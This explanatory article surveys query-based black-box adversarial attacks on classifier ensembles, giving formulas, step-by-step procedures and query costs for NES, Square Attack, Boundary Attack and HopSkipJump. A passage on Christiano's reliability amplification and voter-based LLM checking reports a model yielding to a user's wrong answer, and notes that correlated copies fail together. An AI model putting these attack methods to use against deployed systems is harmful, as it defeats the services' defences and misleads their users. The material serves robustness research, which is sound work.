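# Query-Based Black-Box Attacks on Ensembles Treated as a Single Target

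## What is an aggregated model, and what can an attacker learn by querying it?

An aggregated model, or ensemble, runs several machine-learning models, called members, on the same input and returns one combined answer. Designers build ensembles for accuracy, because the members' mistakes partly cancel, and sometimes for security, in the hope that an input crafted to fool one member will not fool the rest. In a query-based black-box attack, the attacker sends inputs to the ensemble and uses its answers to search for an input that the ensemble as a whole gets wrong. The attacker does this without seeing the members or knowing how many there are.

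### Classifiers and adversarial examples

Most research on these attacks concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed set of K classes. A neural network does this by computing one number per class, the logit, and the class with the largest logit becomes the label. Logits have no fixed scale, so many systems turn them into probabilities with the softmax function:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

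Here zⱼ is the logit of class j. Softmax keeps the classes in the same order, so logits and probabilities give the same label, but it compresses large differences. With two classes, a logit lead of 4 gives the leading class a probability of 98.2%, and a lead of 8 raises that only to 99.97%. This compression matters when several models' outputs are averaged.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, on purpose, so that a model gets it wrong. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, make this precise with a distance measure D and a limit ε, the perturbation budget. A changed input x′ counts if D(x, x′) ≤ ε and the classifier mislabels it. (Some researchers also require that the classifier got the original x right.)

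For images, the usual distance is the ℓ∞ norm, under which no pixel value may change by more than ε. The ℓ₂ norm limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, and the ℓ₀ norm limits how many values change, which suits inputs made of yes-or-no features. None of these norms fits every task. For example, someone disguising malware can alter the file as much as they like, as long as it still works. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm budgets match real threats poorly, but they argue that a model which fails under a small norm budget will almost certainly fail under realistic conditions.

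An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label, which is harder. Researchers usually report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a given attack and budget.

Attackers also differ in what they know: a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model and its parameters, while a black-box attacker can send queries and do little else. Carlini and colleagues want defenders to test against the white-box attacker, in line with Kerckhoffs's principle that security should not depend on keeping the design secret. A defence that stops an attacker with full knowledge also stops one limited to queries, but a defence that stops only the query-limited attacker may not stop one with full knowledge.

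### Several models, one function

Any ensemble of n members fits the formula

F(x) = A(f₁(x), …, fₙ(x))

where each f is a member and A is the aggregation rule, the function that turns their outputs into the answer. Four rules cover most of the literature.

- **Mean probability.** Each member applies softmax to its own logits, and the system averages the resulting probabilities. *Strength in Numbers* (2018) uses this rule.
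- **Summed logits.** The system adds up the raw logits and picks the largest total. Averaging the logits gives the same label, since dividing every total by n changes nothing.
- **Majority vote.** Each member casts one vote for its own label. Jonas and Evans (2020), in *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles*, require more than half the votes and otherwise reject the input. Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models*, give the answer to whichever label has the most votes and break ties arbitrarily.
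- **Unanimity with rejection.** The system answers only if all members agree, and otherwise rejects the input.

The choice of rule can change the answer. Suppose three members look at a picture of a stop sign and have to decide between "stop" and "speed limit":

| | Logit, stop | Logit, speed limit | Probability, stop | Probability, speed limit | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | stop |
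| Member 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.35 | stop |
| Member 3 | 0 | 4.0 | 0.02 | 0.98 | speed limit |
| Combined | 1.0 (sum) | 4.0 (sum) | 0.42 (mean) | 0.58 (mean) | stop, 2 to 1 |

Majority vote classifies the sign correctly. Both forms of averaging get it wrong because the third member is far more confident than the other two. Unanimity rejects the picture. The two forms of averaging can also disagree. If members 1 and 2 each gave "stop" a logit of 1.5, the summed logits would still favour "speed limit" by 4 to 3, but the mean probability of "stop" would rise to 0.55, enough for "stop" to win. This happens because a probability cannot exceed 1, which limits any one member's influence, while a logit has no upper limit.

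Devvrit and colleagues ran into this problem when they summed the logits of three models, each trained on adversarial examples, and attacked the result with full access. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, and let the attack change each colour value by at most 8 steps on its scale of 0 to 255 (a budget of 8/255). The ensemble's robust accuracy was 51.9%, below the best single member's 54.86%. Two members still classified 65.5% and 66.8% of the altered images correctly, but the third classified only 48.8% correctly, so one weak member was pulling the sum towards the wrong class. A majority vote over the same three models had a robust accuracy of 57.4%.

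Some of that gap may come from the attacks, since a vote has no gradient and the researchers had to attack it by other methods. The gap also shrank when they drew members from five defences of nearly equal strength. The best summed-logit ensemble they tested reached 57.9%, and the best vote reached 59.17%.

Unanimity is the hardest rule to push into a wrong answer. If every member prefers the same wrong class, that class also wins the vote and has the highest summed logit and mean probability, so an input that defeats unanimity defeats all the other rules too. Jonas and Evans prove this for averaging. However, an attacker who just wants the system to refuse an input needs to change only one member's label.

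### Why several models might be harder to fool

Near any given input, each member of the ensemble has its own error regions, where it misclassifies inputs. An attacker facing one model needs a point in that model's error regions. Against a strict majority vote of three, the attacker needs a point where two members' error regions overlap and both members give the same wrong label. Jonas and Evans call this overlap joint vulnerability, and a voting defence is effective only to the extent that the overlap is small.

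Models that learned the same task often fail on the same inputs, which is why an adversarial example built on one model frequently works on another (a transfer attack). Devvrit and colleagues attacked pairs of models separately and measured the cosine of the angle between the two perturbations, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Two models trained by one method, TRADES, averaged 0.485. A TRADES model paired with one from an older form of adversarial training averaged 0.2. Even that lower average shows that the differently trained models share some weaknesses, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and two random directions in that many dimensions would nearly always have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero.

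Designers therefore try to make the members differ from one another. *E-SMAD* (Naseem, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains several "student" networks to imitate one teacher. It softens the teacher's confidence in the wrong classes by a different amount for each student, so that the students draw different boundaries between classes, and then averages their logits. *E-SMAD* reports lower attack success rates, but all four attacks it tested rely on gradients, so the results don't show how the ensemble would fare against an attacker who only sends queries.

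Proofs give better evidence that ensembles can help. Jonas and Evans counted the test images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, for which they could prove that no adversarial example exists within the budget. They could prove this for 72.7% of images with a single robust model, 78.1% with an averaging ensemble of two models, and 85.6% with an averaging ensemble of ten. These guarantees hold against every attacker, including one who uses queries. However, MNIST is an easy dataset, and the method already required a lot of computation there.

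Some AI safety researchers hope to get reliable behaviour by combining copies of a model that sometimes fail. In *Universality and Security Amplification*, Paul Christiano calls one version of this problem reliability amplification: combining several agents that are probably corrigible (cooperative and open to correction) into a group that is more likely to be. He imagines a copy of himself that goes wrong by chance on one day in a million, and a group that does so on one day in a billion. The scheme he proposed in 2016 resembles a majority vote. Three sampled agents talk, each proposes an action, they vote on which proposals they approve of, and the system picks at random among the most approved. If each agent is bad with independent probability ε, two or more are bad with probability of about 3ε², or three in a million when ε is one in a thousand. This estimate holds only if failures are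 independent and the good copies are good on every input. Christiano says some inputs break the second condition. If ten copies see the same corrupting argument, he writes, "we'll just have ten copies all of whom are behaving incorrigibly." He calls such an input an attack and treats it as a separate problem, security amplification, for which he proposes splitting questions into pieces too simple to carry the attack.

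An adversarial example against an ensemble is an attack in this sense, and correlated errors do measurable harm even when nobody is searching for them. In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, Watts and Sokol (2026) had n copies of a language model check each proposed answer, accepting it if at least k approved and otherwise generating a new one. On a maths problem where a scripted user insisted on a wrong solution, the older model GPT-4o-mini gave a wrong answer 62 times out of 100. With six checkers and a threshold of four, 15.6% of accepted answers were wrong. They estimated that more checkers could reduce failures to one in a trillion at 50 times the original cost if all bad answers were equally convincing, or about 109 times if some were more convincing than others. They prove that failures fall exponentially with cost,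 provided that some safe answer wins approval more often than every unsafe one. An attacker who chooses the input can search for cases where this condition does not hold.

### The attacker's target is F

To attack an ensemble by queries, nobody has to solve for the members one at a time. The attacker's problem is to find an x′ within the budget such that F(x′) is wrong, and the individual f's appear nowhere in that statement. When the system returns scores, the attacker can work with the margin

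m(x′) = F_y(x′) − max F_j(x′), over all classes j other than y

where y is the true label and F_j is the combined score of class j. The margin is negative exactly when the system gets the input wrong, so the attacker tries to push it below zero. *Strength in Numbers* uses the same quantity in a white-box test, but computes it from each member's own logits. A query attacker computes it from the combined scores, and the calculation is the same whether F contains one network or fifty.

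The cost is lopsided too. Each query makes the defender run all n members, while the attacker sends one input and reads one answer.

Ensembles can still protect a system. Adding members changes F, and if that removes every wrong answer within the budget, as it provably did for some of Jonas and Evans's digits, no search will find one. The protection then comes from F itself, and hiding the members would add little because the attacker's search never used them.

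### How much the answer gives away

What the attacker can do with F depends on how much of its output comes back. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, start from the case where a query returns the probability of every class and then take information away. With accept-or-reject systems added at the end, the levels look like this:

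| Feedback | What comes back | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| All scores | A number for every class | The members' separate outputs and the gradient |
| Top score only | The winning label and its score | How the other classes compare, including any the attacker is aiming for |
| Ranked labels | Some or all labels, in order | How far apart they are |
| One label | The winner | Any change too small to alter the winner |
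| Accept or reject | One bit | Which class or which objection decided it |

Real services sit at different points on this scale. At the time of the paper, Google Cloud Vision returned scores for a varying number of top classes, and those scores did not add up to one. Google Photos attached labels without scores. With only two classes, some of the levels give an attacker the same information, since a top probability of 0.58 means the other class has 0.42.

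Ilyas and colleagues measured how much harder an attack becomes when the target returns less information. Their target was a single image classifier, not an ensemble, and they ran targeted attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. With all scores visible, the attack succeeded on 99.2% of images and took a median of 11,550 queries. With only the top label and its score, it succeeded on 93.6% and took a median of 49,624. With only the top label, it succeeded on 90% and took a median of 2.7 million.

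The paper cites Clarifai's image-screening service, which charged $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500. At that price, the first attack would cost about $22 per image and the last about $6,500. Withholding the scores made the attack more than two hundred times as expensive but stopped it on only a few of the images.

A refusal to answer can still give an attacker information, even though it seems to reveal less than a label would. If an ensemble answers only when its members agree, an attacker who knows this rule learns from each refusal that the members disagree at that point.

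## How does an attacker follow the scores without seeing any gradient?

An attacker who gets numerical scores back can tell whether a change to the input helped, and by how much. The gradient gives, for every input value, how fast the score would rise if that value went up a little. Anyone with full access to a neural network can compute it in one backward pass, but an attacker limited to queries has to estimate it from differences between the returned scores or work without it.

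The attacker follows a single number, S(x), computed from the ensemble's combined output. In an untargeted attack, S can be the margin m(x), which the attacker must push below zero. In a targeted attack, it can be the probability of the target class, which the attacker must raise.

### One value at a time

The most direct way to measure a slope is to nudge one input value up, then down, and compare the answers. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, built an attack on this formula:

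∂S/∂xᵢ ≈ (S(x + h·eᵢ) − S(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h

Here eᵢ changes only value i, and h is a tiny step, 0.0001 in their experiments. Estimating each slope takes two queries. Their largest target was Inception-v3, a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Its input images are 299 × 299 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 268,203 values in total. Estimating one full gradient therefore takes 536,406 queries, and an attack of a few hundred steps would need more than a hundred million.

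ZOO avoids this by never computing a full gradient. It picks 128 values at random, uses 256 queries to estimate their slopes, adjusts those values and picks again. For the ImageNet test, the researchers also confined the changes to a coarse 32 × 32 grid, which they enlarged to fit the image. This left only 3,072 values to choose from. In at most 1,500 rounds, or 384,000 queries, the attack got a wrong label on 88.9% of 150 photographs.

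When a network is very confident, softmax pushes its probabilities close to 0 or 1, so small changes to the input barely change the scores. Chen and colleagues therefore used the logarithms of the probabilities. For a single network, log pₐ − log p_b exactly equals the logit difference zₐ − z_b. The same holds for an ensemble that sums its logits and applies softmax to the total. If the ensemble averages probabilities instead, taking logarithms still stretches the scale but does not recover logit differences.

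### Every value at once

Ilyas and colleagues changed all the values together, using random noise, with a method called natural evolution strategies (NES). It replaces the slope of S at the point x with the slope of S averaged over a small cloud of points around x:

S_σ(x) = E[S(x + σδ)]

The vector δ holds one independent draw from the standard normal distribution for each input value, and σ sets the width of the cloud. The same average can be written as an integral over all points z, where p is the density of the noise:

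S_σ(x) = ∫ S(z) · p(z − x) dz

In this form, x appears only inside p. Moving x slides the cloud along but leaves the score at any fixed point z as it was. To find the slope, then, one only has to differentiate the noise density, and for Gaussian noise the answer is known: ∇ₓ p(z − x) = p(z − x) · (z − x)/σ². Since z − x is just σδ, this gives

∇S_σ(x) = E[S(x + σδ) · δ] / σ

The attacker chooses the noise vectors and can query the scores, so everything on the right-hand side is available. The attacker draws some vectors, queries the noisy inputs, multiplies each vector by its score, averages the results, and divides by σ.

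The derivation needs S to be bounded, so that the integral exists and the derivative can move inside it. It does not need S to be differentiable, or even continuous. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so they qualify whatever aggregation rule produced them. (Log-probabilities have no lower limit, but an attacker can cut them off at some floor.)

The name NES is a little loose here. Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2020) note in *AdvFlow* that the original method also rescales the gradient using the Fisher information matrix, and that attacks on classifiers omit this step. If the noise has the same fixed width in every direction, though, the rescaling would change only the gradient's length.

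Used as it stands, the formula gives very noisy estimates. If S(x) is 0.6 and σ is 0.001, every sample contributes roughly 600 times a random vector, and the useful information lies in small differences between those huge contributions. Ilyas and colleagues therefore used each noise vector twice, once added and once subtracted:

g = average of [S(x + σδ) − S(x − σδ)] · δ / 2σ

The large common part cancels, leaving the difference that the noise made.

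A toy example shows how the estimator handles a score with no usable gradient. Suppose an image has two values, x₁ and x₂, and an ensemble chooses between two classes. The correct class scores 0.9 wherever 2x₁ + x₂ is below 1.3, and 0.4 everywhere else. The gradient is therefore zero everywhere except on the line 2x₁ + x₂ = 1.3, where the score jumps and the gradient is undefined. The attacker starts at x = (0.4, 0.4), where 2x₁ + x₂ is 1.2, sets σ to 0.1 and draws four noise vectors.

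| δ | S(x + σδ) | S(x − σδ) | Contribution to g |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.1, −0.3) | 0.4 | 0.9 | (−2.75, 0.75) |
| (0.5, −1.2) | 0.9 | 0.9 | (0, 0) |
| (−0.8, −0.6) | 0.9 | 0.4 | (−2.00, −1.50) |
| (0.3, 1.1) | 0.4 | 0.9 | (−0.75, −2.75) |
| Average | | | (−1.38, −0.88) |

The exact gradient of the smoothed score at this point is (−1.61, −0.81), so the estimate from eight queries is fairly close. Because both components are negative, raising x₁ or x₂ lowers the correct class's score. If the attacker adds 0.05 to each, 2x₁ + x₂ becomes 1.35, the correct class's score drops to 0.4 and the other class wins with 0.6.

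The estimate depends heavily on the width of the noise. With σ at 0.001, the line would be about 45 noise widths away, so all eight answers would be 0.9 and the estimate would be zero. The smoothed score always has a slope, but a few queries can measure it only if some of them land on the far side of the line.

Once the attacker has an estimate, the next input is

x_new = clip(x − η · sign(g))

for a score that has to fall, with a plus sign for one that has to rise. The sign function throws away the sizes of the slopes, so every value moves by the same amount η. The clip then pulls back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original image. Ilyas and colleagues used η = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, so five steps in the same direction use up a value's whole budget.

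The attack estimates each gradient from 50 noisy copies of the image, made by adding 25 random vectors and their opposites. This estimate is very rough because the image has 268,203 dimensions. With k random directions in d dimensions, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is around √(k/d). Here that is about 0.01, so each step is almost at right angles to the best direction. The attack still makes progress because the small part of each step that lies along the true gradient adds up over many steps, while the random parts largely cancel.

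If an ensemble averages its members' probabilities, the estimate g for a target class is the mean of the estimates the attacker would get by querying each member separately with the same noise. Each query therefore measures all the members together, however many there are. The ensemble can still be harder to fool than a single member, because the members' slopes partly cancel where they point in different directions. The combined score then changes more slowly, and the attack may need more steps.

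### The 2018 results and Google Cloud Vision

Ilyas and colleagues tested the method on Inception-v3 with 1,000 random ImageNet photographs, a random target class for each and a limit of one million queries. They kept the same settings for every image, as an attacker who can't tune against the target would have to. The attack took a median of 11,550 queries, or about 230 steps. They estimated that this was two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than earlier gradient-estimation attacks needed, but they did not run the two side by side. ZOO also had a somewhat different goal, which was to minimise the ℓ₂ size of the change instead of working within an ℓ∞ limit.

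A system that returns only its top label and score poses a new difficulty. The target class is nowhere in the answer for the original photograph, so there is no score to follow. Ilyas and colleagues got round this by starting at the other end, with a real image of the target class. Their partial-information attack then works as follows:

1. Clip the target-class image so that no value differs from the original photograph by more than a wide limit, at first 0.5.
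2. Estimate the gradient of the target class's score and take a step that raises it.
3. If the step pushes the target class out of the visible results, try a smaller one.
4. Tighten the limit slightly and repeat. If no step keeps the target visible, loosen the limit again and tighten it more gradually.
5. Stop when the limit reaches ε and the target class is still on top.

The attack starts with an image of, say, a dog and gradually changes it towards the original photograph while the system still labels it a dog. This attack needed a median of 49,624 queries, about four times as many as an attack that uses every score.

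The attack also worked on Google Cloud Vision, which had several thousand labels and no published list of them. The service labelled a photograph of skiers "skiing" and "ski", and "dog" did not appear among its answers. Starting from a photograph of a dog, the attack produced an image that looked like the skiers but was labelled "dog" with a score of 91%. The perturbation budget was 0.1, twice that of the ImageNet tests. A demonstration on one photograph gives no success rate, but it does show that the attack can work without knowledge of what runs behind the interface, whether one network or several.

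### Coin flips instead of Gaussian noise

Also in 2018, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues turned an older optimisation method, simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), into an attack in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. The attacker flips a coin for every input value to get a vector v of +1s and −1s, then queries x + cv and x − cv for some small c. The estimated slope for value i is the difference between the two scores divided by 2c·vᵢ. The attacker averages this over many vectors, takes a step and clips the result as before. The attacker uses coin flips because dividing by a Gaussian draw close to zero would make the estimate very large.

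One test of attacking through scores alone placed JPEG compression, which is not differentiable, in front of an ImageNet classifier and allowed pixel changes of at most 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. Images built to fool the same classifier without the compression reduced its accuracy to 15%. SPSA, which queried the classifier and the compression together, reduced it to 0%. The compression had therefore blocked one way of finding adversarial examples without eliminating them.

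SPSA did no better than a gradient attack where good gradients were available. A CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial examples kept 51% accuracy under SPSA and 47% under an attack that used true gradients. SPSA succeeded and the gradient attack failed on only 0.2% of images.

The method can also require many queries. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) ran it with batches of 8,192 for 40 steps, or at least 327,680 queries per image. That is acceptable for a researcher testing a model in-house, but less so for someone paying by the query.

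Uesato and colleagues thought the choice between SPSA, NES and ZOO mattered little. Qiu, Custode and Iacca (2021), in *Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies*, found large differences between methods on hard tasks. In targeted attacks on the network ResNet-50 with a limit of 10,000 queries, NES succeeded on 4% of images. CMA-ES, a method that keeps a population of candidates and learns which directions of noise work best, succeeded on 77%. But they ran NES with a population of one, so the gap probably comes more from that setting than from the method.

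### No slope at all

Random search drops the gradient estimate altogether. The attacker makes a random change, keeps it if the score improves and discards it otherwise. The best-known version comes from Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, and its ℓ∞ form takes one query per round:

1. Cover the image in vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each colour in each stripe by +ε or −ε at random.
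2. Choose a square at a random position. It first covers 5% of the image, about 67 pixels on a side for Inception-v3, and shrinks on a fixed schedule.
3. Inside the square, reset each colour to its original value plus ε or minus ε, with one coin flip per colour.
4. Query the result and keep the change only if the margin has fallen.
5. Stop as soon as the label is wrong.

Every value sits at the edge of its budget from the start, so the attack uses no queries on small changes. Changing solid squares also reduces the number of queries. On ResNet-50, the attack took 73 queries on average with squares, but 401 when it changed the same number of scattered pixels with independent signs. Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute this to the early layers of convolutional networks, which apply small filters to patches of neighbouring pixels. A solid square covers more whole patches than any other shape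 of the same area.

The results for Inception-v3 can be set beside those for NES:

| Attack | Goal | Budget (ε) | Success | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | one chosen label | 0.05 | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Square Attack | one chosen label | 0.05 | 100% | 2,859 |
| Square Attack | any wrong label | 0.05 | 99.7% | 24 |
| Square Attack | any wrong label | 4/255, or about 0.016 | 94.6% | 391 |

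The attacker's goal makes far more difference here than the choice of algorithm. Accepting any wrong label cuts the median from 2,859 queries to 24, while switching from NES to Square Attack cuts it by a factor of about four. That factor is approximate because the two rows come from different experiments. The perturbation limit also matters. Changes of 0.05 are visible, and cutting the limit to about a third raises the median sixteenfold. On another network, VGG, the median at 0.05 was a single query, so the initial stripes alone made it misclassify at least half of the images.

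Such medians also leave out the images on which the attack fails, which are most of the images when the network is robust. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked a handwritten-digit classifier trained on adversarial examples, using 50 fresh starts of up to 20,000 queries each, or up to a million queries per image. The classifier still labeled 88.25% of the images correctly, almost the same as the 88.13% it labeled correctly under the best attack with full access to the network.

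Averaging by itself gave much less protection. Andriushchenko and colleagues also attacked a defence that averages one network's outputs over many random points near the input, much like an averaging ensemble. Its robust accuracy on ImageNet had appeared to be 76.1% under a gradient attack, but Square Attack reduced it to 0.4%.

### Query counts in 2025 and 2026

The basic tools have changed little since then. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) still lists noise-based gradient estimates and random search as the common methods. In *Random Logit Scaling*, which proposes a defence that falsifies the scores, Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) say the strongest score-based attacks need dozens of queries, compared with thousands when the attacker sees only labels. "Dozens" fits the untargeted medians at a generous budget, but it would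 be far too low for an attacker who needs one particular label or an invisible change.

Some newer attacks replace the ε limit with the requirement that the image look natural. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses an image generator to redraw the photograph in small steps, each steered by the target's scores. With 720 queries per image, this attack cut average accuracy across eleven ImageNet models of varied design to 12.1%, compared with 17.7% for the strongest attack in the comparison that did not query the target. These figures aren't comparable with the 2018 ones, because without the ε limit there are many more ways to change an image so that a model misclassifies it.

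### Why large images cost more, and how attackers get round it

Measuring the slope for each of d input values separately takes 2d queries. If the attacker instead estimates the gradient from k random noise vectors, the quality of the estimate scales as √(k/d), so an image with ten times as many values still needs ten times as many noise vectors for an equally good estimate. NES appears to need few queries mainly because it uses a poor estimate of the gradient.

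The simplest remedy is to search a smaller space. On ZOO's 32 × 32 grid, d falls from 268,203 to 3,072, and 25 noise vectors give a cosine of about 0.09 instead of 0.01, measured against the part of the gradient the grid can express. This works because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar slopes, so a coarse pattern keeps much of the effect. Another attack, Bandits, uses the same regularity. As Dolatabadi and colleagues describe it, it also carries information from one step to the next, since successive gradients resemble each other.

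But a smaller space may not contain an adversarial example. Chen and colleagues found that even an untargeted attack on a photograph of a bagel failed on the 32 × 32 grid. They then tried a harder task, getting the network to classify the photograph as "grand piano", a class to which it gave a probability of 0.0006%. The attack began on the 32 × 32 grid and moved to 64 × 64 and then 128 × 128. It first succeeded in round 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries. Without this gradual enlargement, it had not succeeded after 20,000 rounds.

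Attackers can also use knowledge from other models. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) divides these methods by whether the knowledge comes from a surrogate (a model that stands in for the target) or from an image generator. AdvFlow uses a generator trained on ordinary images. It applies the NES estimate to the generator's internal code instead of the pixels, so the changes follow the structure of the picture, and then clips the result to the budget. *GreedyPixel* (2025) uses a surrogate to rank the pixels by importance and tries the highest-ranked ones first, which lowers the average query count.

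A surrogate can also supply the attack's starting point. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) started a label-only attack on ResNet-50 from a perturbation made with CLIP, a public model of images and text. The average number of queries fell from 10,522 to 2,350, and half of the images needed no more than 12. Andriushchenko and colleagues object that savings of this kind ignore the resources needed to train the surrogate, which are substantial for ImageNet. That objection is much weaker when the surrogate is a model that anyone can download.

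## How can an attack work when only the final label is returned?

Many systems return only a label, without scores. The label is constant within each class's region of the input space and changes only at the boundaries. If an attacker changes an image slightly and queries again, the label will almost always stay the same, so the estimated slope will be zero. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018) point out in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* that minimising such a step function directly is a combinatorial problem, which is infeasible with thousands of input values.

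The final label is still useful at the decision boundary, the surface where the label changes, because even a tiny step there can change it. An attacker can find this boundary with few queries. The attacker starts with the original image and any other image that has a different label. Somewhere on the straight line between them, the label changes. The attacker queries the midpoint, keeps the half whose ends have different labels, and repeats. Ten queries of this binary search narrow the crossing to about a thousandth of the line's length. If the line crosses the boundary several times, the search finds one crossing, which may not be the nearest. The search works the same way on an ensemble as on a single network because it uses only the final label.

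Most label-only attacks therefore start with an input that already gets a wrong label but looks nothing like the original, then use queries to move it closer to the original. Because the label is wrong from the start, researchers often report how much the input still differs from the original after a given number of queries, and count the attack as a success once the difference falls below a threshold.

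### A random walk along the boundary

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the first effective attack of this kind on ImageNet classifiers. Their Boundary Attack works as follows:

1. Start from an input with a wrong label. If any wrong label will do, draw every pixel value at random between 0 and 255, and redraw until the system stops returning the original label. If the attack needs one particular label, start from any image that already has it.
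2. Propose a sideways step. Draw Gaussian noise, scale it to a small fraction of the current distance from the original image, and adjust the result so that this distance stays the same.
3. Query the new point. If it no longer has a wrong label, reject it and draw another.
4. Otherwise, move slightly towards the original and query again. Keep the new point only if its label is still wrong.

The attack adjusts the sizes of its sideways and inward steps as it goes. A smooth boundary is nearly flat at small scales, so a small random step from a point on it has about an even chance of landing on either side. If far fewer than half of the sideways steps keep a wrong label, the steps are too long for the boundary to be roughly flat across them, so the attack shortens them. If the share is close to half or higher, it lengthens them. The inward step also grows or shrinks with its success rate, and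 the attack has converged when this step shrinks to zero.

The Boundary Attack's final changes were about as small as those from attacks with full access to the model. On ResNet-50, its median squared change per input value was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for Carlini–Wagner and 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ for DeepFool, which both used true gradients. Cheng and colleagues later objected that Brendel's group had run Carlini–Wagner with a single setting for every image. When Cheng's group tuned it for each image, its average ℓ₂ change was 1.94, compared with 3.77 for the Boundary Attack after about 261,000 queries. Some of that gap comes from the query limit, since the Boundary Attack was still improving.

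Running the attack to convergence on ResNet-50 took an average of 1.2 million queries per image over 20 images, but a usable result can take far fewer. In one example, Brendel and colleagues turned a photograph of a Dalmatian into one of a tiger cat while the network kept labelling it a Dalmatian. After around 10,000 queries, a person would see only the cat.

They also attacked two commercial Clarifai models, one for brand names and one for celebrities, without using the confidence scores that the service returned. The attack succeeded on the examples they show, but these models were harder to fool than the ImageNet networks, and some altered images had slightly visible noise. The researchers picked a few images with clear logos or faces, so the test gives no success rate.

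The Boundary Attack is slow partly because it discards much of the information from its queries. A rejected step shows that one direction leads back to the correct label, but the attack uses this only to tune its step sizes.

### Estimating a direction from labels

One way to use more of the answers is to build a substitute for the missing score. Ilyas and colleagues did this by measuring how well a wrong label survives random noise. They made 50 copies of the current image, changed every value in each copy by a random amount of up to 0.001, and queried them all. When the system returns only one label, the substitute score amounts to the share of copies with the target label. That share is near zero just outside the target region and rises as the image moves inside, so it changes gradually where the label jumps. (This is the smoothing that lets NES work on a score with jumps, applied here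 to the label.)

They then used the substitute in place of the top label's score in their partial-information attack. Each gradient estimate used 50 points and each point needed 50 labels, so one step took 2,500 queries. The substitute is also imprecise. If the true share is a half, an estimate from 50 copies will typically be off by about 7 percentage points.

The attack needs so many queries mostly because it collects 50 labels at each point in place of one score. That change alone would multiply the query count by 50, and the attack's median query count was 54 times that of the same approach when given the top label's score.

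Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, avoided the substitute score by working directly at the boundary. Suppose x lies on the boundary, and let φ be +1 where the label is wrong (or is the target label, in a targeted attack) and −1 elsewhere. The attacker draws B random vectors u of length 1, takes a short step r along each, and computes

v = average of φ(x + r·u) · u

The attack averages the vectors after flipping the sign of those that don't lead to a wrong label. When the boundary is nearly flat, the parts of the vectors that run along it tend to cancel and the parts perpendicular to it add up, so the average estimates the boundary's normal, the direction that leads most directly into the wrong-label region.

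The earlier two-value example shows this at work. The ensemble got the label right wherever 2x₁ + x₂ was below 1.3. Starting from the boundary point (0.45, 0.4), four queries give:

| u | Label at x + r·u | φ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.96, −0.26) | wrong | +1 | (0.96, −0.26) |
| (0.38, −0.92) | correct | −1 | (−0.38, 0.92) |
| (−0.80, −0.60) | correct | −1 | (0.80, 0.60) |
| (0.26, 0.96) | wrong | +1 | (0.26, 0.96) |
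| Average | | | (0.41, 0.56) |

The true normal points along (0.89, 0.45), so the estimate is about 27 degrees off after four one-bit answers.

Chen and colleagues prove that the expected estimate lines up with the true gradient as r shrinks to zero. At a finite r, the cosine of the angle between them is at least

1 − 9L²r²d² / (8‖∇S‖²)

where S is the hidden margin by which the wrong label leads, d is the number of input values, and L limits how quickly the gradient of S can change. The error term contains r²d², so they make r proportional to 1/d.

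Each round of HopSkipJump starts with a binary search between the current image and the original to find the boundary. The attack then estimates the normal, using 100 random vectors at first and more in later rounds. Finally, it tries a long step along the normal and halves the step until the label is wrong. The next binary search starts from the resulting image. Since the binary search never lands exactly on the boundary, more of the random vectors fall on one side than the other. The attack corrects for this by subtracting the average value of φ from each value before multiplying by u.

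How much accuracy does the attacker lose by seeing only the sign of each change? Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors*, worked this out for q random directions at right angles to one another. The average squared cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is

(1/d) · (2(q − 1)/π + 1)

With exact slopes along q directions, the squared cosine between the estimated and true gradients would be q/d, where d is the number of values in the image. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, 200 directions give a typical cosine of 0.25 with exact slopes and 0.20 with only their signs. An attacker who has only the signs needs about π/2 times as many directions, or 57% more, to do as well. Ma and colleagues derived the formula for signs for a different attack, but it relies only on the signs of the slopes, so it also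 describes HopSkipJump where the boundary is close to flat. A label is therefore nearly as useful as a score once the attacker is at the boundary, though reaching the boundary and returning to it after each step takes extra queries.

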